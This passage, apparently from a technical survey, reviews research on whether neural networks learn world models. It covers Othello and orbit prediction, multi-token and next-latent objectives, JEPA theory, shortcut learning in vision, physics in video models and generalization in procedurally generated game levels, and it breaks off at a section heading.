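To measure how a network extrapolates in general, Vafa and colleagues repeated the test over many small tasks. Inductive bias is the kind of solution that a learning system tends toward when its data permit several. Their inductive bias probe starts from a proposed world model, given as a function φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its answers m(x) for other inputs. After doing this with 100 sets of labels, they compute two scores:

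R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers for inputs that lead to different states. A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

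Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to Othello and to a lattice, in which each token moves a walker left, right or not at all along a line of up to five positions. They compared transformers with several architectures that carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, including LSTM and Mamba. All the pretrained networks almost always predicted legal moves. The table compares them with copies that were fine-tuned in the same way but never pretrained.

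| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

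On the five-position lattice, the pretrained transformer scored lowest of the five architectures tested. In Othello, pretraining did not change the transformer's R-IB, but it made the model more likely to treat different boards as the same.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that this happens because predicting the next token only requires a network to tell apart states that allow different continuations. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. When they computed D-IB separately for the two kinds of pairs, the Othello transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of states with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. All five architectures showed the same pattern in both worlds. When networks fine-tuned to output the whole board got it wrong, the board they produced often had exactly the right legal moves. The taxi networks' grouping of crossings by their exits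 looks like the same effect. This effect explains only part of the shortfall, because 0.63 is also far from perfect.

Linear probes can read nearly all of the board from a similar Othello transformer, so low scores do not mean that the network lacks it. Many solutions fit 100 random labels, and fine-tuning presumably favors whichever features are easiest to use. The scores also depend on the amount of data. Going from 10 to 500 examples raised the Othello transformer's D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58. When the new task followed a simple rule about the board, judging which color had more discs, the transformer's accuracy was 96% with pretraining and 75% without. The probe therefore seems to measure which distinctions a network uses first, and these did not include the full board for the networks tested.

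### Changing the inputs: Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighboring positions are initially as unrelated as those for distant ones. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. The network's accurate predictions suggest that later layers may recover the positions nonlinearly. Still, vectors that encode position poorly make distances, and therefore forces, harder to compute.

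More bins make the problem worse. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the unexplained share of the variance grew roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore means training on about 2.2 times as many tokens to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as plain numbers. This supplies the map directly, but small errors add up when a network continues from its own predictions, and some generated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the best noise level, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks with bins at every data size tested. Without noise, networks with bins were sometimes more accurate on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues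 found that bins worked better.

Even the improved networks did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the stretch of past positions that the network sees. In Newtonian mechanics, two successive positions are enough to find the next one. For a short time step Δt and a star of mass M at the origin,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (GM rₜ / |rₜ|³) Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With a context of 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the long context had learned something like Kepler's solution, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

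The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better. If each observed position has an independent error of size σ, continuing the straight line from two of them gives an error of √5σ, or about 2.2σ, while fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out much of that error. A lower prediction error therefore need not mean that a network has found deeper structure, and choosing the network with the lowest error here would have meant rejecting the one that represented forces.

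Neither solution is a lookup table. The ellipse compactly describes every orbit in the training data, and the two solutions should make different predictions only in situations absent from that data. If something pushed the planet, a two-position network should recover as soon as both positions came after the push, whereas an ellipse fitted to the whole history would mix two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based solution would generalize further in this way.

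The formula above makes the force a simple combination of the two inputs and the correct output, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions almost has to compute it. This makes the force result somewhat less surprising. The task was also easier than Vafa and colleagues' version, since every star had the same mass and all the data used one time interval. The right context length depends on the world being modeled. Two positions are enough to determine the next point of an orbit, but working out an Othello board takes more than the last two moves.

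### Predicting several tokens ahead

Researchers can also leave the inputs alone and add something for the network to predict. In multi-token prediction, the network has k outputs that predict the next k tokens at once, and training minimizes their average loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where T is the length of the sequence and m runs from 1 to k. After training, the network generates text with the first output only, just as an ordinary network does.

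The clearest benefits appear on the star graph, a puzzle in which several separate paths lead out from a start node. The input lists all the connections, the start and the goal, and the network has to write out the path that reaches the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has a single exit. In ordinary training the network sees the correct earlier nodes, so it soon learns the shortcut of following that exit at each later step, and it picks the first step at random. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that once the network has learned this shortcut perfectly, learning the correct first step is at least as hard as learning parity, where a partly correct guess does not lower the loss.

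Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

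The extra tokens give the network no new facts about these puzzles. Predicting the next token perfectly already requires the correct first step, but training fails to find it. Huang and colleagues explained why for a two-layer transformer on a star graph with three-node paths. In these paths, the second token ahead is the goal, so predicting it gives the first layer a clear training signal to look up the goal. The second layer can then find the connection leading into the goal and identify the node before it. With next-token prediction alone, the training signals for the two layers are entangled, and the network does not learn this backward search.

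Multi-token training does more than remove the shortcut. In binary trees, where every step requires a choice, next-token training worked with enough data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. However, in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a version that predicted the whole path at once solved the small star graphs but failed when there were five paths or when paths had 20 nodes.

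### Belief states

Hu and colleagues describe what a network would need to retain in order to predict everything that follows. A belief state is a summary bₜ of the sequence so far that is as useful for predicting the future as the full sequence:

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | bₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ).

For random legal games of Othello, the board and the player to move are enough.

Even perfect next-token prediction provably does not guarantee a belief state in the final layer. Suppose each sequence consists of two random bits followed by a copy of the first. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so the final layer at the first position can discard it. The transformer can look it up again when it needs to predict the copy.

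Perfect multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a world model either, because each output predicts one future token separately. For example, the next two bits might always be equal after one opening and independent after another. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, a model can give the correct probabilities without distinguishing the openings. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also warns that models trained this way may still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of their environment.

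Networks can succeed in practice even without a guarantee. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer by next-token prediction on a stream in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 only if the two differ. An ideal observer who does not know where the stream started can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A linear readout from all the layers together recovered these states. Distances between the states in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

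The final layer alone did not contain this structure. That fits the example with the copied bit, where the network can drop a distinction from its output and still keep it in earlier layers for later use. It also limits what follows from Vafa and colleagues' explanation, because states with the same legal continuations may be hard to tell apart near the output, where fine-tuning most easily picks up features, but still be distinct in earlier layers.

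### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a loss that pushes the final layer toward a belief state. Let hₜ be the final-layer activity after token t. A small second network receives hₜ and the next token, and produces a prediction ĥₜ₊₁ of the transformer's next internal state. The total loss is

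L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ₁ · d(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL( p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁) ).

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures the distance between the real and predicted states. The third compares the token probabilities computed from each state, and its gradients flow only through the predicted state. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. Training treats the real state as a fixed target, which helps prevent the transformer from making its states easy to predict by removing information from them. The second network is not needed after training.

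In the example with the copied bit, the state after the second bit must contain the first bit, because the copy comes next. The new loss requires that state to be predictable from the previous state and the second bit, so the previous state must also contain the first bit. The general proof repeats this step. If both predictions are perfect, one can read a token from hₜ, update the state, read the next token and continue to the end of the sequence, so hₜ must contain everything relevant to the future.

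Predicting one state ahead is enough for this guarantee. Teoh and colleagues also train on predictions several states ahead, but this only provides a richer learning signal. Besides speeding up learning, the one-step loss rules out solutions that the next-token loss would allow, without using any data beyond the original sequences.

On their version of Countdown, accuracy was 33.1% with next-token prediction, 39.2% with multi-token prediction one step ahead and 54.8% with next-latent prediction one step ahead. At eight steps ahead, multi-token prediction nearly caught up, with 57.3% against 58.7% for next-latent prediction. Next-latent prediction also solved close to 100% of star graphs with up to seven paths of seven nodes. Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer, which reads sequences from both ends and has a similar guarantee, began to fail at that size and trained more than three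 times as slowly. On taxi rides with forced turns, multi-token and next-latent prediction did equally well and both beat next-token prediction.

The gains on ordinary text were small. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on standard benchmarks. Average accuracy was 58.8% with next-token prediction and 59.2% with the best next-latent version, though that version was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

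More surprisingly, the small second network, which users would normally discard, learned a transition rule that worked well beyond the training length. The task was to track a series of rearrangements of five objects, and the training sequences had 12 steps. The two-layer transformer failed on longer sequences, but the second network, applied repeatedly to its own output, was more than 95% accurate at 36 steps.

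A belief state still needs only the information that helps predict the training data. If the data are shortest taxi routes, it can leave out streets that no shortest route uses. If the data are undisturbed orbits around a single kind of star, the ellipse and the planet's position and direction of travel are enough to predict all of the planet's future motion, so they also form a belief state. Next-latent prediction would therefore not favor Newton's solution over Kepler's on such data.

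### Labels that add information

Multi-token and next-latent prediction take their targets from the training sequences. A learner with unlimited computation could work out those targets without the added loss, so the loss can only make a solution easier to find or rule out some alternatives. A label that the sequences do not determine adds information about the world. For example, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy star, but a force label carries information about that mass.

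Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried both types of target on planetary motion. They added losses for predicting force, energy and angular momentum, calculated from the simulator's masses and velocities, which were not among the input tokens. A separate loss used only the recorded positions and required the network to predict how its representation of a body would change as the body moved.

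Training on angular momentum improved the network's generated orbits, even though the angular momentum output isn't used to generate them. The benefit of the position-based loss varied with the other targets and with how the network represented coordinates. Christou and colleagues also found that a better readout of a physical quantity does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. A network can learn to output energy without using it to compute the next position.

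A label can affect what a model learns even when the inputs already determine the label. In Vakalis's experiment, labeling the hidden coefficient added no information, but it replaced a very weak incentive to learn the coefficient with a strong one.

### Predicting representations instead of observations

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) go further than next-latent prediction by dropping the loss on observations. They train a network so that its representation of one observation predicts its representation of a related one, such as the next frame of a video. This lets the network ignore unpredictable detail, but it also permits a useless solution called collapse, where every input gets the same representation and the prediction is always perfect. A version called LeJEPA prevents collapse by requiring the representations to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every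 direction.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this training recovers the true variables of the world. Let z be a list of N hidden variables, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. An unknown process turns z into an observation, and the network turns the observation into a representation h(z). The hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and they change by

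z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are. Training minimizes the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². The smallest possible value is 2(1 − ρ)N, and a network reaches it only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The representation is then the true state seen from another angle.

The proof relies on nonlinear features being less predictable than linear ones. A feature that is linear in the hidden variables has a correlation of ρ between successive states, while its quadratic and cubic counterparts have correlations of ρ² and ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore mixes in less predictable features and raises the loss.

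Klindt and colleagues considered all worlds in which the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by a function of their current value plus noise. Among these worlds, the guarantee holds only when the variables are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable feature is a curved function of the true variable. Slightly imperfect training does less harm than non-Gaussian variables. If the representations have exactly the required variances and correlations, and the loss is δ above its minimum, the squared error of the recovered state is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11.

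A rotation preserves distances, so a planner that only has to move close to a goal can work as well with h(z) as with z. But each number in the representation may mix several variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to slide a cup while leaving a nearby knife alone, which is difficult if one number combines the positions of both. No test of the distribution can reveal the mixing, because a Gaussian looks the same after any rotation.

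Zheng and colleagues instead use the observations, looking for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies between variables and observations. For example, if one variable affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 2 and 3, there are four dependencies. If a rotation mixes the variables, each mixture affects all three pixels, and the total rises to six. They proved that this method recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects do not cancel out. It works on an already trained network, so the separation comes from an added assumption about the world and needs no labels.

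Klindt and colleagues' experiment with a simulated two-joint arm shows how much the guarantee depends on the training data. When they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process, the true angles and the learned representation predicted each other linearly with an R² of up to 0.95. When they used recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy, the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation, although a linear readout still recovered the two angles with an R² of about 0.8 at the best frame spacing. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

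Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk, because goal-directed behavior covers only a small part of the possible states. For the arm, a random walk brings the data closer to the only distribution for which the theorem holds. Random walks also gave the taxi networks better maps, though for different reasons.

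## Vision and video models: new combinations, shortcuts and physics

Many pixel features in photographs and videos can predict the right answer, but only some reflect how the scene works. A network has learned a shortcut if it relies on a feature, such as the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs, that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Two studies from 2018 made the problem of shortcuts widely known. In one, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', and networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so recognizing the hospital helped them predict pneumonia during training. Their accuracy often fell on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

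Robert Geirhos and co-workers tested image classifiers on pictures such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin texture. People usually named the shape, while the standard networks of the time usually named the texture. After training on pictures with randomized textures, a network with the same architecture relied mostly on shape. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but classifying ordinary photographs had not required it.

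Simplicity bias is one explanation. A more specific one is that gradient descent changes the weights on larger features faster. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, a texture feature always equals 3y, and a shape feature always equals y. A network multiplies each feature by its own weight, starting at zero, and adds the results. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the texture weight grows three times as fast. Training stops when the output equals y, with weights of 0.3 for texture and 0.1 for shape. Texture then contributes 0.9 of the answer and shape 0.1. If a test picture combines the texture of one class with the shape of the other, the network classifies it by texture.

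Texture and shape were equally reliable in training, but once a network has removed most of its error by using texture, little error is left to strengthen its use of shape. Memorizing and copying compete in a similar way in small networks. Features that take several layers to compute are also harder to learn, because each layer gets only a weak training signal until the others pass on something useful.

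Simplicity bias can favor the general rule over a shortcut, as in modular addition, where the general rule was eventually the simpler solution. Networks learn a shortcut when the training data fit it as well as the intended rule and the shortcut is simpler, so one remedy is to choose data that the shortcut cannot fit.

### A grid of combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this remedy with a design that separates the amount of data from its variety. They choose two features, such as color and shape, and give each n possible values. Each value appears in training with only k values of the other feature. The network has to name both features, and the test uses the n(n − k) combinations left out of training. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid might look like this:

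| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Blue | Test | Training | Training | Test |
| Green | Test | Test | Training | Training |
| Yellow | Training | Test | Test | Training |

The training set includes every color and every shape, but only 8 of the 16 possible combinations. If each object can appear in 8 positions and 12 rotations, there are 768 training images. Adding positions would add images but no new combinations.

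With n = 3 and k = 2, a standard image network was close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations, but its accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on new ones. In every dataset, it still recognized one of the two features fairly well. On colored digits, its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to well below the one third expected from guessing. This suggests that the network used color as a shortcut. Each color appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so the network could use color to rule out the third digit, which is the right answer in every new combination.

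More images of the same kind did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set up to fourfold with n = 3 and k = 1, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on new combinations. This is a harsh test, because at k = 1 each color appears with only one shape, so the network cannot learn from any number of images whether to use color or shape. More images also did not help in a fairer test with k = 2 on photographs of real objects.

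More varied combinations did help. With ten digits, ten colors and 60,000 training images, accuracy on new combinations was 66% when training covered 40% of the grid and 95% when it covered 80%. Increasing the number of values also helped, even with k fixed, when training covered a smaller share of the grid. These results agree with the task-diversity threshold in the regression experiments.

### Representations that add up

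In the networks that handled new combinations well, the representation of an image was close to a sum of one vector for each feature:

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square).

If this holds exactly, the network can work out a new combination from familiar ones. In the grid above, no training image shows a red triangle, but

u(red triangle) = u(red circle) − u(blue circle) + u(blue triangle),

and all three combinations on the right are in the training set. The other seven missing combinations follow in the same way. At k = 1 this is impossible, because no two training combinations share a color or a shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that k = 2 is enough for any n, provided that the representations are exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent.

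The proof concerns networks that already have additive representations. Acquiring them took far more variety:

- When training covered less than about 10% of the grid, accuracy on new combinations was at chance. Even probes trained on all combinations identified the features less than 80% of the time.
- Between 25% and 75%, such probes were almost perfect, but the networks themselves reached only 60 to 80% on new combinations.
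- Above 75%, the additive formula explained more than 80% of the variance in the representations, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most datasets.

In the middle range, the network contained the information, but not in a form its output layer could use on new combinations. Additive structure and accuracy rose together, though the experiments did not change one while holding the other fixed. The accuracies are also somewhat too high, because Uselis and colleagues picked the stage of training that scored best on the test combinations.

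Large pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors for each feature value in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. With two combinations per value, the better model for each dataset exceeded 90% on some features, but neither model was reliable on all of them. A likely reason is that even huge image collections lack most combinations of feature values. In LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, combinations such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

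### Video generators outside their training range

Videos add motion, so there are also physical laws to learn. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from videos and then generate new ones from noise. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue et al., 2024) trained diffusion models from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. The model had to generate the rest of each video from its first three frames, which showed the balls' speed.

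A model trained on 3 million videos of balls moving at constant speed had a velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. This is nearly perfect, because the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. For example, one mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

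Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate similar training cases instead of learning general rules. When all the balls in the training videos moved fast, the models tended to speed up slow balls. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to a fast ball moving left, so the models were not simply copying the training case with the nearest velocity.

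In another experiment, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares. When given opening frames with a blue ball, the model turned it into a square in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Pairwise comparisons of features showed that the model was most likely to preserve color, followed by size, velocity and then shape. The training data correspond to a grid with k = 1, but the model could have avoided the error by preserving the shape in the opening frames.

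The models did better on cases that fell between familiar ones. They handled missing speeds if the gap in the training range was narrow, and new pairs of collision speeds if training pairs surrounded them. They could also learn to handle new combinations of objects. In a simulator with eight types of objects, each scene contained four types, for 70 possible sets. When a model was trained on six sets that together included every pair of types, human judges found 67% of its videos of new sets physically wrong. This fell to 18% with 30 training sets and 10% with 60. Each set added 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with the variety. The experiments by Uselis and colleagues are better evidence that variety, rather than the amount of data, is what matters.

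### A pendulum law learned from video

Later results with pretrained generators are more favorable. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. None of them could produce a normal swing before fine-tuning, and the loss contained no physical equations.

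The most demanding test used the fact that a pendulum swings more slowly when it swings widely. For a largest angle θ in radians, the period is approximately

T(θ) = T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the period of very small swings. Between 10° and 60° the period grows by 7.1%. A model that had learned only the simpler law for small swings would keep it constant. The terms responsible for this effect made up just 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six generators reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. To pass, a model's typical result had to be closer to the true period than to the constant one, so it could get the size of the effect partly wrong.

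Li and colleagues also halved, replaced or stopped the earthquake partway through a video. The most accurate generator, Wan, followed 60 of 63 such changes, which it could not have done by replaying a training video.

Some failures came from wrongly inferring the starting conditions. Given a single opening frame of a lamp released at 60°, the video generator Hunyuan kept the lamp motionless at that angle. When it was instead given two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, it continued the motion, and wider swings correctly had longer periods. Every training video began with a lamp at rest, so the model may have learned that a lamp in a single opening frame is not about to swing.

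These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch and tested them on speeds and sizes well outside the training range. The six generators had already learned from large video collections, and the new pendulums were only moderately longer or shorter than those in training. More complex scenes remain difficult for video models. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that they generally do worse when the outcome of one physical law sets the starting conditions for another, and when scenes are real instead of simulated.

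### Prediction error on impossible events

V-JEPA, Meta's family of JEPAs for video, learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video (latent prediction). In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is either still there afterwards or gone. For each video they measured what they call surprise, the distance between the predicted and actual representations of later frames. The model is right if surprise is higher for the impossible video, so chance is 50%.

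V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark and 66% and 62% on two others, without training on the task. A model that predicts pixels scored slightly above untrained networks. The kind of training video mattered more than the amount. Training on clips of people handling objects gave near-chance results on IntPhys, while 128 hours of tutorial videos were enough for more than 70%. V-JEPA was good at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape, but it scored close to chance on collisions and on whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos.

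The high score did not carry over to *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer.

| Model | Prediction target | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video code | 85.4% | 49.4% |
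| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | None | Not reported | 96.4% |

These scores date from mid-2025, and each is the best of several runs with different settings. Cosmos, which predicts codes from a network trained to reconstruct videos, scored 85.4% on the simpler test, so success on that test does not require V-JEPA's objective.

Training on more naturalistic video did not improve performance on an intuitive physics test. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models scored 52 to 54%, including a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than a million hours of video.

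### What the error measures

A model's prediction error may be larger on an impossible video for reasons unrelated to physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), a ball falls toward either a solid platform or a gap, then stops or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling farther is possible only over the gap. In both cases, V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped. Its errors therefore seemed to reflect physics over the gap, but they were backwards for the platform, where the error was smaller when the ball passed through solid material. With one fixed cutoff for classifying a video as impossible, the model was right 81% of the time over gaps and 27% over platforms.

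The error can also come from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the error over the whole video with the error at the place and time of the violation. Early in the training of a V-JEPA model on children's head-camera video, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of 150 pairs. In 19 pairs, only the whole-video measure was correct. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

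*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) used probes instead of the surprise score. The probes' accuracy at telling possible from impossible IntPhys videos rose sharply about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's layers, from near chance to between 85 and 95%, then fell again toward the output. The surprise score uses the output, so it may miss some of what the model represents.

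A physics engine would compute an object's motion once and reuse it to judge whether an event is possible. In V-JEPA 2, the part of the activity that encodes the direction of motion barely overlapped with the part that separates possible from impossible events. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate representations for different tasks, although both depend on the same early processing of local motion. Similarly, the Othello network's many local rules support accurate predictions without forming one general procedure.

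### Comparing generators with latent predictors

These tests measure different abilities, so they don't show that latent prediction teaches physics and video generation does not. A generator has to produce the whole future, including exact speeds and positions. V-JEPA only has to produce a larger error for one of two supplied videos, and if a ball vanishes in one of them, it can do this without representing the ball's speed accurately.

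*LikePhys* (2025) describes a test for generators that is closer to the V-JEPA test. The test adds the same noise to a physically valid video and a matching invalid one, then checks whether the model removes the noise more accurately from the valid one.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared video generators with a V-JEPA 2 model. They ran three generators backwards from existing videos to recover their internal activity, then trained linear probes on that activity to separate physically possible events from impossible ones. The best generator averaged 81% across two benchmarks, compared with 71% for the V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the compressed codes that the generators receive as input performed at chance, so the generators must compute this information themselves.

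The ten-point difference is less clear because Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers. That lowers V-JEPA 2's score, because its early layers contain little of this information.

| Study | Training objective | Training data | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Remove noise | Simulated balls, from scratch | Velocity errors in generated videos |
| Li and colleagues | Remove noise | Large video collections, then simulated lamps | Whether generated swings follow pendulum laws |
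| Garrido and colleagues | Predict representations | Natural videos | Which of two videos gives the larger error |
| Esmati and colleagues | Both kinds | Large video collections | Whether probes can identify impossible events |

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from three video generators, and that editing activity along the probes' directions changed the motion in generated videos. It also warns that a model can represent these quantities and still produce physically impossible videos if it doesn't update them correctly over time.

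In the V-JEPA tests, the model observes events but cannot affect them. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may need to act on objects to learn how they interact. Su and colleagues likewise propose adding data about an agent's own actions and movements.

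## Agents in simulated worlds: varied levels, added predictions and adaptive curricula

An agent in a game or a simulated room affects what it observes next, unlike a video model. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. Because a program generates the levels, researchers can choose exactly how many an agent trains on and test it on new ones. These tests measure the agent's skill but don't identify which goal it has learned.

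### Familiar levels and new levels

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) trained some agents on sets of CoinRun levels and others on mazes where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it. Every agent in the table trained for 256 million steps, so larger sets provided more variety but not more experience.

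| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels solved | CoinRun, new levels solved | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 128,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Agents trained on 100 levels of a harder version of CoinRun with many coins scored an average of 14.0 on those levels. The average on training levels fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The average on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of training levels forms an implicit curriculum, because the skills agents learn on some levels help them on others.

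*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* also tested ways to improve generalization in agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than weight decay or altering the images. Random actions take the agent into situations its own policy would avoid, much as random walks did for the taxi networks.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the level-count experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a further experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one to reach the next. They became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost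 nothing about the game's levels in general.

Larger networks did better on new Procgen levels, but in several of the small-network experiments, larger networks memorized more. One possible reason is that a general policy can fit a game's training levels as well as memorized moves can, but needs enough capacity to recognize varied scenes. Because the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, widely applicable heuristics may still be enough to play them well.

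### First-person views and richer surroundings

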